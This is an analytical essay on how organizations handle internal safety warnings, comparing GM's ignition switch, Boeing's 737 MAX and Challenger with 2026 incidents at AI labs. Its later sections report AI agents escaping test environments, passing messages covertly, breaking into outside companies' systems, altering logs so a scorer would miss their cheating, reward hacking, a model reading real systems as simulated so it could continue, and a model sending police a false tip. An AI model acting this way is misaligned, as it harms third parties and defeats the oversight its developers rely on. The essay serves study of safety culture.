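GM fitted the ignition switch to the Saturn Ion from 2002, to the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004 and to several less popular models. A spring-loaded plunger inside it should have held the key in the Run position. GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimeters to move the key from Run to Accessory. The switch turned with less, so a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and the power assistance for the steering and brakes. In a crash, the airbags might not inflate, because they depended on the key being in Run.

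GM accepted a statement of facts when it settled a criminal case with the U.S. Department of Justice (2015). According to that statement, the supplier tested early versions of the switch in 2001 and 2002 and repeatedly scored them "Not OK". The supplier warned that a stronger switch could strain other components, delay production and raise costs. GM's engineer for the part, Raymond DeGiorgio, answered that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. Soon afterwards he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt.

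This departed from GM's own standard, but it was not normalization, because customers had not yet driven the car and there was no run of safe trips to reassure anyone. GM's board later hired the law firm of Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to explain the delay. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, states that DeGiorgio had approved the switch alone and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not know this until 2013.

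### Why GM filed stalling under convenience

Complaints began almost immediately. One GM employee, whose car had shut off when it hit a pothole, wrote that she did not like to imagine the same thing happening to a customer with children in the back seat. GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries in November 2004. In February 2005 it told dealers, but not customers, that the engine could stall and that drivers should take nonessential items off their key rings.

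The proposed fixes then went to two committees. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes one that included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that somebody would notice if a problem in one system affected another. In March 2005, its members saw a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". In May, a quality manager opened a second inquiry, noting that GM had to buy Cobalts back from customers. Engineers agreed to change the key, then dropped that plan too.

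Two of GM's safety executives drove a Cobalt that June and confirmed that a driver's knee could switch it off. GM acknowledged this in a press statement but told a newspaper that it was not a safety issue. A reporter at another paper found it "pretty funny" that anyone could pretend it wasn't one.

GM's engineers considered a stalled car a nuisance because a driver could still steer and brake, with more effort. They did not know that the airbags would be off. GM's staff consistently told Valukas that cost should not matter once they had identified a safety problem, but they were free to weigh it when the problem was classified as one of "customer convenience". Like NASA's "acceptable risk", the label made further action seem unnecessary, but NASA's reviewers had at least examined the hazard before applying theirs.

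The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejects the idea that GM did not know better. In a letter to Valukas, it accused him of leaving out material that showed GM's top managers treating stalling as a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* cites more than 300 safety recalls for stalling and a court case in which GM contested the same question and lost. GM's lawyers may have known this when its switch engineers did not. But in the first inquiry, the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager correctly concluded, without knowing about the airbags, that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous enough. The manager wanted a remedy whatever it cost, but the others disagreed.

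Cost may have influenced the diagnosis itself. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, argue that company-commissioned legal reports stop after finding no deliberate trade of safety against money. In their view, people under pressure unwittingly play down the risk before they ever weigh it against money. GM's staff had heard both that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and that "cost is everything". GM was also cutting engineers and giving more work to those who remained. Valukas himself declined to conclude that the cost-cutting had no effect.

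The low price of the rejected key is evidence that GM's managers did not knowingly trade lives for money in 2005. Putting it in all of the roughly 2.2 million cars GM had recalled by the end of March 2014 would have cost under $2.2 million. Even a manager who cared only about the company's money would have spent that if they had known people would die.

### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorized a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM did nothing about the cars already on the road. Crash records for the newer cars soon began to look different, but the parts list still showed the same switch in all of them. One GM investigator noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 models and wondered whether the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). DeGiorgio denied changing it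 when asked in 2009, and again later under oath. He told Valukas's team that he did not remember doing so. He has said of his work at GM that he "didn't lie, cheat, or steal".

People outside GM understood the problem sooner than its own staff did. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash linked the position of the key to the airbags. GM staff did not make that connection until 2009, though Valukas found that GM's own databases held the information they needed. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a product safety team had meanwhile tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were warning that it might have to pay punitive damages. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the answer by taking two switches apart and comparing them, which any of GM's investigators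 could have done.

The unchanged part number had the effect Vaughan calls structural secrecy, because one department relied on another's misleading records. Unlike her examples, it resulted from one man's decision, and his motive is still in dispute.

### The nod, the salute and the missing notes

Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014) and that he could not identify any actual decision-maker. He also described two habits that GM employees had named. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed that something should happen and then did nothing (GM Authority, 2014). In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outward at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's.

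Some staff told Valukas that they took no notes in safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. GM had also trained employees to avoid certain words in writing, such as "defect", and to write instead that a part "does not perform to design".

The economists' formula for how hierarchies lose warnings fits GM poorly, because it covers only warnings that fail to reach the next level. At GM the warning reached committee after committee, and the people there often agreed with it, but each group could assume that another would act. Managers at Nokia hid bad news because they feared their superiors, whereas a GM employee could agree with a warning and not act on it, without hiding anything.

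GM was already slow to act on known dangers before the ignition switch defect. The businessman Ross Perot, who sat on its board in the 1980s, said that when someone at GM saw a snake, the company hired a consultant on snakes and formed a committee. Jennings and Trautman quote him as adding, "The snake hasn't bitten anybody yet, so you just let him crawl around."

### Twenty months outside the recall process

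By spring 2012, according to facts GM accepted, some GM staff knew that the switch could stop the airbags from inflating and that people had died. Under GM's formal process, the matter would have gone from investigators to a weekly meeting, then to two committees and finally to three vice presidents, who usually decided within about a week of the committees' review. The law then gave GM five working days to tell its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

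The GM staff responsible for recalls kept the faulty ignition switch "offline", outside the usual recall process, for about 20 months. They feared damage to the business and wanted an answer ready for every question that regulators, reporters and customers might ask. During those months at least one more person died, and GM twice gave the regulator presentations on how promptly it dealt with safety defects. Until about the spring of 2013, its dealers kept selling used cars with the faulty switch under a certificate that covered the ignition system.

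The recall began in February 2014 with about 700,000 cars. In the 2015 settlement, GM paid $900 million and acknowledged 15 deaths. DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) linked 124 deaths to the switch. Federal law had no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so prosecutors charged the company with concealing facts from its regulator and with wire fraud.

This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that GM drew from Valukas's report in 2014. Chief executive Mary Barra said the report had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no employee who had traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. At a House subcommittee hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the chairman said incompetence on this scale was "far more troubling than a cover-up", and Representative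 Diana DeGette objected that the report blamed many individuals but nobody in high leadership.

Valukas's firm had worked for GM before, and he was among the lawyers who represented the company in the 2015 settlement. His account of 2004 and 2005 is persuasive and supported by documents. For the period after 2012, the facts in the settlement deserve more weight because GM accepted them against its own interest. According to the settlement, people at GM knew of a deadly defect and put the company's presentation first.

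### What the 737 MAX software did

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could bring the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, say Boeing chose to modify the 737 because of competition from Airbus. This was faster than designing a new aircraft, and airlines could avoid expensive simulator training if regulators accepted the MAX as a variant of the old plane.

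Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed maneuvers, when two kinds of sensor agreed, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let it act on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane carried two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight. If that sensor was stuck on a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

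The aviation rules that should have prevented this depend on how engineers classify a failure. No single fault may be able to cause a "catastrophic" failure, and the probability of one must be below about one in a billion per flight hour. The probability limit is about one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure and one in 100,000 for a "major" one. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so the rules did not require the company to guard against the loss of one sensor.

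The classification assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A sensor failed on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and all 189 people aboard died. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew find the switches that cut off the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. The airline put the plane back into service. After the crash, the FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed,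 killing 157 people.

### Engineers who asked, and specialists the FAA overruled

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, is the fullest account of what Boeing's employees knew. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Notes from a 2013 meeting warned that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. In 2016 the FAA agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the official who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become.

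Many of the people checking the design for the FAA were Boeing employees whom the agency had authorized to act for it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39 percent of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't measure how often pressure changed a decision, but because of it, Boeing's managers had a warning about problems in the system for raising concerns two years before the first crash.

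Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 program in June 2018 that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing airplane. He wanted the company to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson later told Congress that when he pointed out that the military stopped work for less, the program's head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Investigators did not blame factory errors for the two crashes. But the program's head had the power to act and, by Pierson's account, understood the warning and gave a commercial reason for refusing.

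FAA managers also overruled their own specialists. Some specialists thought that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and wanted Boeing to protect the cables. Boeing objected, and FAA managers sided with the company. They did the same over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Neither decision caused a crash, and managers may sometimes be right to overrule a specialist. But the committee criticized them for doing so at Boeing's request, when the FAA's job was to check Boeing.

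The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX did not settle on one explanation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists its main themes, which include both a mistake, "faulty design and performance assumptions", and a choice, a "culture of concealment". Barkett and colleagues treat the MAX as a case of normalization, which they say does not depend on anyone knowingly accepting a danger. Yet they also write that "Boeing's engineers knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns, which is closer to the rival account, that managers overruled warnings.

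People can also conceal something they believe is harmless. Nothing in the record suggests that Boeing's managers expected MCAS to bring down an airliner, but they understood that describing it fully might cost the company money. Because they kept quiet, regulators and airline pilots had no chance to tell them they were wrong about the danger.

### The door plug, and Boeing since

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the two seats nearest the hole happened to be empty. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September to reach damaged rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. They did not record the work, so no inspector checked it.

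The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight to follow its rules for removing parts, and that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" breaches of those rules. This is the Boeing episode closest to normalization of deviance in the everyday sense, because workers had skipped a written procedure many times, audits had recorded it, and planes had kept flying. It differs from what Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers analyzed each departure from the rules and argued for accepting it.

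An expert panel that Congress had ordered to examine Boeing's safety culture began work before the door plug failed and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. It also found that staff were confused by the several ways of reporting a concern and doubted that they could do so without retaliation. Boeing had set up new reporting systems after the MAX crashes, but employees did not necessarily trust them.

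After the door plug failure, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines, alleging, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to sign off on a MAX the colleague had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The 2016 survey had recorded this kind of pressure. The FAA raised the production cap to 42 a month in October 2025. In November a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the two crashes at the government's request, though he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

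Another old classification became public in January 2026, two months after an engine tore away from a UPS cargo plane taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, killing the crew of three and people on the ground. The plane was an MD-11, a model Boeing took over when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Investigators found a broken bearing part where the engine joined the wing. They also reported that Boeing had told airlines in 2011 about four earlier failures of the part and said these would not create a "safety of flight condition".

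### Mistake, choice or power

Volkswagen is a clear contrast. Its engineers wrote software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the diesel cars' pollution controls fully on only for the test, so they cannot have believed that the cars met the limits.

The Challenger case is much more disputed. Vaughan concluded that NASA's staff had followed their rules and misjudged the danger. She told Davies (1996) that she started with documents written at the time and interviewed people only afterward, because she expected their memories to have changed after such a public disaster. Boisjoly was one of the engineers who taught her how the boosters worked. She also complained that the presidential commission had heard too little from working engineers.

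The commission put more weight on the managers' choices. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly and McDonald agreed. In a 1989 article with two co-authors, Boisjoly warned against letting the organization's role obscure individual responsibility. McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), maintains that the launch went ahead below the temperature at which the motor was qualified. If so, the managers broke a rule, though Mulloy read the rule differently.

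In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. Thiokol's engineers did not share the managers' belief that night. They lost because the managers had the authority to decide without them. Perrow thought that calling this a shared culture hid the fact that the managers had overruled the engineers.

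One of Vaughan's answers is that amoral calculation would have been bad calculation, because an accident was bound to hurt NASA far more than a delay. This rules out managers who knew the true odds, but not managers who weighed the schedule against odds that past success had made look tiny. Suppose a manager would certainly lose 1 unit from a delay and would lose 1,000 from an accident. Launching then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of an accident is below 1 in 1,000. Even a wholly selfish manager would launch at the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers quoted, but would wait at the 13 percent that statisticians later estimated.

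Her answer to Perrow is stronger. She does account for power, but places it earlier and higher up, with Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders, who made the bargains over budgets and schedules. She told Davies that such outside pressures "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways". She also rejects the idea that calling something a mistake excuses everyone involved. She wants the officials who made the bargains held responsible, as well as the managers on the call.

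Vaughan's account is convincing for the flight reviews of 1984 and 1985, when engineers and managers recommended launches together. It is less convincing for the caucus during the 1986 teleconference because, as Perrow objects, managers used their authority there. That does not make them amoral calculators, since they may have sincerely believed that the O-rings would seal.

### What evidence would separate the accounts

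People arguing about these cases often conflate whether managers recognized the danger with whether they hid anything. The cases look different when the two questions are answered separately.

| Episode | Did the people deciding recognize the danger? | Did they hide anything? |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring reviews, 1984–85 | They knew of the damage but thought the joint would hold | Mostly not, though some summaries left out key facts |
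| Challenger teleconference | They heard the engineers' fears and judged them unproven | Marshall's managers did not tell the top officials |
| GM's inquiries, 2004–05 | They knew of the stalling but not of the airbag failure | They admitted the stalling in public |
| GM, 2012–14 | Yes | Yes, from the regulator |
| Boeing's MCAS, 2012–18 | Some had warnings, but the design assumed pilots would cope | Yes, from the FAA and from pilots |
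| Boeing's door plug | Probably not | No sign of it, but nobody recorded the work |

Full amoral calculation requires a yes in both columns. Only GM after 2012 clearly meets this requirement, and even there the staff seem to have delayed a recall they expected to make rather than decided to leave the cars on the road permanently. Vaughan's account fits best where people knew of an anomaly, wrote it down and argued openly that it was tolerable. Neither account fits MCAS well.

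Private documents from the time are the best evidence, especially where they differ from what the same people said in public. Secrecy alone proves little, because even honest people may keep quiet on account of lawyers, regulators or reporters. Failing to run an easy test is also evidence, since someone who wants to know whether a part is safe will usually run one. GM's investigators left the two switches unopened for years, which suggests either indifference or a wish not to find out.

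Another test is whether the decision depended on cost. Managers who accept a hazard when stopping would be expensive, but fix a similar one when stopping is cheap, are weighing the danger even if they would never describe it that way. GM failed to make a fix that cost less than a dollar, which suggests that its engineers did not see a danger in 2005. Boeing's managers knew that simulator training was expensive. If colleagues with the same facts but no responsibility for the schedule reach a different conclusion, as GM's performance manager did, the facts alone do not explain the error.

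Vaughan could reconstruct what people at NASA believed because the agency required a written argument for every launch. The GM investigators had 41 million documents, but many people had deliberately taken no notes at the meetings where those present nodded in agreement.

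## What has happened to internal safety warnings at AI labs?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep a record that falls somewhere between NASA's and GM's. Their software logs what a model does, often to the minute, and the models write out much of their reasoning as they work. Outsiders know far less about what the staff said to one another, which they learn about from the companies' own reports, a few news stories and former employees.

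### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into other companies' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. These dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

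The models ran as agents, copies of a model that each work alone on a task using software tools. OpenAI meant to keep most of them apart from one another and, in many tests, off the internet, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The company's chronology does not record whom the team told.

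On June 27 a security monitor detected something searching for open connections inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way further into the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI took it offline only after that. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Over two days the responders removed credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. They told the service's developer about the flaw on July 6, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

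According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the staff on call had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders thought they were dealing with a break-in through a software flaw, and their response was sensible for one. The earlier sightings suggested a different problem, that agents kept looking for ways out and told one another what they found. Fixing one flaw would not stop that, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

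This looks like structural secrecy, because each group had part of the information and nobody was responsible for combining it. OpenAI partly blames its categories, writing that behavior of this kind does not always "fit neatly" among ordinary safety or security incidents. GM's engineers had a similar difficulty with a stalling car, which they classified as a convenience issue, though OpenAI seems to have had no category for agents that conspire.

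Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. A monitor flagged odd activity inside OpenAI on July 19. On July 20, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI staff worked out that the attack had come from their own test.

### Could have, or should have

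In its summary, OpenAI states that weaknesses in how it handled early signs "also contributed to this incident", and that some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response", an admission that the company failed to do something it owed. The technical report, published the same day, has "could have" in the same place, which grants only that an earlier response was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both quote the "could have" wording.

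Both versions add that this is hindsight, and the point has some merit for June 27. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The point has less merit for May, when the agents OpenAI caught were in training and breaking two plain rules.

The account of the missed signs also comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior, but their task covered only July 7 to July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The May and June decisions fall outside that period. Meanwhile, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, which would give any company a reason to word its account carefully.

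The May sighting is a lost warning, at least in the sense that the people who restarted the tests in July did not have it. The June decision is closer to an accepted anomaly, because staff saw agents break the rules and let the test continue. But one such decision does not amount to normalization. OpenAI has not published its reasons for continuing the June test, and nothing it has published shows staff citing what happened in May as a reason.

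OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests, where they might have helped. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That claim is probably a little generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from investigating this incident.

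Some of the witnesses were AI agents, a group with no counterpart at NASA or GM. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote that what it saw on the board was "clearly unethical" and left, but they warned nobody. Other agents worked on altering the logs of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would not count them as cheats. Unlike inspectors examining a burned O-ring, investigators of AI incidents can't assume that the thing they are examining hasn't tampered with the evidence.

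### The update that "felt" slightly off

Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had overruled a warning that reached the right people in time. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published a long explanation on May 2.

Before the launch, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one. Automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, as did the reactions of a small number of users who tried it. But some expert testers, who talked with the model in sessions that staff informally called "vibe checks", reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly bothered by its tone and style, and did not explicitly say that it was too eager to please. Staff had discussed that tendency, known as sycophancy, but OpenAI's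 launch checks did not include a test for it.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few testers' subjective impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were in the same position as Boisjoly when NASA pressed him for a number. In this case, the available numbers were misleading as well as incomplete. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People tend to like being agreed with, so the model's flattery improved the same measurements that outweighed the testers' concerns.

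This warning was overridden, and no anomaly had been accepted beforehand. Unlike the fitter's report, it reached the decision-makers intact, but they gave more weight to a chart. The harm was easier to undo than at NASA, since a company can withdraw software within days. OpenAI promised afterwards to block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements look good. On June 27, 2026, a different group of people, facing a different kind of question about a hacking test, also decided to carry on, so it isn't fair to treat that decision as a broken promise.

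### Incidents that nobody at Anthropic saw

Anthropic found break-ins by its Claude models only because OpenAI had admitted to a break-in of its own. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases of models gaining access to a real organization's systems, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

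The earliest of the three break-ins dated from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic discovered that its search had skipped a batch containing evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. That evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the first three organizations, and they hadn't noticed anything either.

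This case is more like Turner's incubation period than normalized deviance or a silenced warning, because everyone went on believing that the tests were sealed, and nobody saw an anomaly or gave a warning. Anthropic watched some of its riskiest tests as they ran, but for the rest it generally had only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic admits that months of work on security had overlooked tests, above all those run by outside partners.

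After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude read those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. No staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic has to rely on models to monitor its models.

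### An explanation that lasted two months

The July post called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its makers' intentions. Anthropic based this judgment on the models' written reasoning, where the models kept concluding that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. The company expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further alignment work could deal with the risk.

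The August post had already named two faults in the models, and in September Anthropic withdrew the first explanation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. By then it had run experiments on the most worrying case, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task, and that it was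 willing to risk harm to finish.

Thiokol's first explanation of burned rings, holes in the putty, had the same attraction, because engineers could adjust the putty while flights continued. If Anthropic's first explanation had stood, closing an internet connection would have settled the matter. Anthropic publicly abandoned that explanation within about two months, whereas the booster team was still defending its analysis the night before Challenger's launch. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose, which is a decent reason for a weak first analysis, but an early report can still do damage if readers remember it and miss the correction.

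Anthropic also found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's argument that everything was simulated convinced them too. The result would have been false reassurance like the kind Nokia's executives got from managers who feared them, though fear would have played no part.

The September post has another similarity to the history of the O-rings. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults and described them in its system cards, the documents a lab publishes about a new model. It wrote that the incidents were more severe but did not represent "categorically new failure modes", much as NASA's readiness reviews had come to describe burned rings. The similarity is only partial, because Anthropic called its incidents serious and did not offer the earlier cases as a reason to relax. But it kept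 developing and releasing models with a fault it had documented, in a form that had so far looked tolerable, which is at least how an accepted anomaly begins.

### Alarms that reviewers dismissed

The clearest sign of acceptance at Anthropic comes from training, and the company reported it itself. Labs train models partly by giving them many automated tasks and rewarding good scores. A flawed task may let a model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's monitors flagged suspicious tasks, and a person decided what to do about each one. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It found that in some cases reviewers had dismissed flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks had stayed in training longer than they should have.

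Anthropic thinks this may have contributed to the break-ins. To test the idea, its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the company's released models did so to the same degree. The experiment shows that training concentrated on such tasks can produce the behavior, but the effect of the smaller number that slipped through is still unknown.

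This counts as an accepted anomaly because people with the authority to remove a flawed task reviewed it and let it through. It is also a lost warning, though an automated one. Whether it amounts to drift depends on figures that Anthropic has not given. A reviewer who has found forty-five of fifty flags mistaken will reasonably start to doubt the next one. If most of the dismissals were correct, the reviewers were doing the filtering that any large organization needs, with some errors. If they dismissed more and more flags as the pile grew, production pressure was lowering the standard. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag, which suggests that it found them too loose.

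### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on several more "unintended" actions by its models. In one case, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the police department's form to submit a made-up tip about having seen someone in the area. According to the report, Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

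The Philadelphia police department's system marked Claude's false murder tip as spam, and no detective acted on it. But the police did not hear about it from Anthropic for two months, a delay they called "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also led with the delay.

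The model sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its July search, but that search covered hacking tests, and the tip came from a different kind of exercise. OpenAI's leaders had likewise dealt with the immediate software flaw and missed the wider pattern. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic saw the tip in July and dismissed it, or raised it and was ignored, so the episode shows slow detection. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

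### What departing staff have said

Company reports leave out what employees tried to say and could not. Former staff began to disclose some of it in earnest in May 2024, when the two leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, left the company. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI dissolved the team, though Fortune (2024) reported that some members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

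The same month, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company released former employees from the terms. A rule like this also keeps the colleagues who stay from hearing why others left.

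In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, usually called "Right to Warn", that asked AI companies to end such agreements and let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

These complaints were mostly about priorities, which makes them hard to classify. Leike's team did not point to a particular defect that managers then ignored, so his testimony shows disagreement and production pressure but not an ignored warning. A more specific account concerned the safety testing of GPT-4o before its first release in May 2024. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* repeats an anonymous employee's statement to The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process,"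 the employee said. OpenAI answered that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the employee was right, OpenAI had decided the answer before the test, as Boisjoly's colleague suspected NASA had. But this rests on one anonymous account, which the company disputes.

KFGO summarized three alarms that came from OpenAI employees within a week in February 2026. A researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. An engineer posted that he had begun to feel an "existential threat" from AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The first two are public statements of concern, and they don't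 show whether anyone had raised the matter internally or what happened if they did. The public evidence can't settle whether the third was punishment for giving a warning or an ordinary dismissal that happened to follow one.

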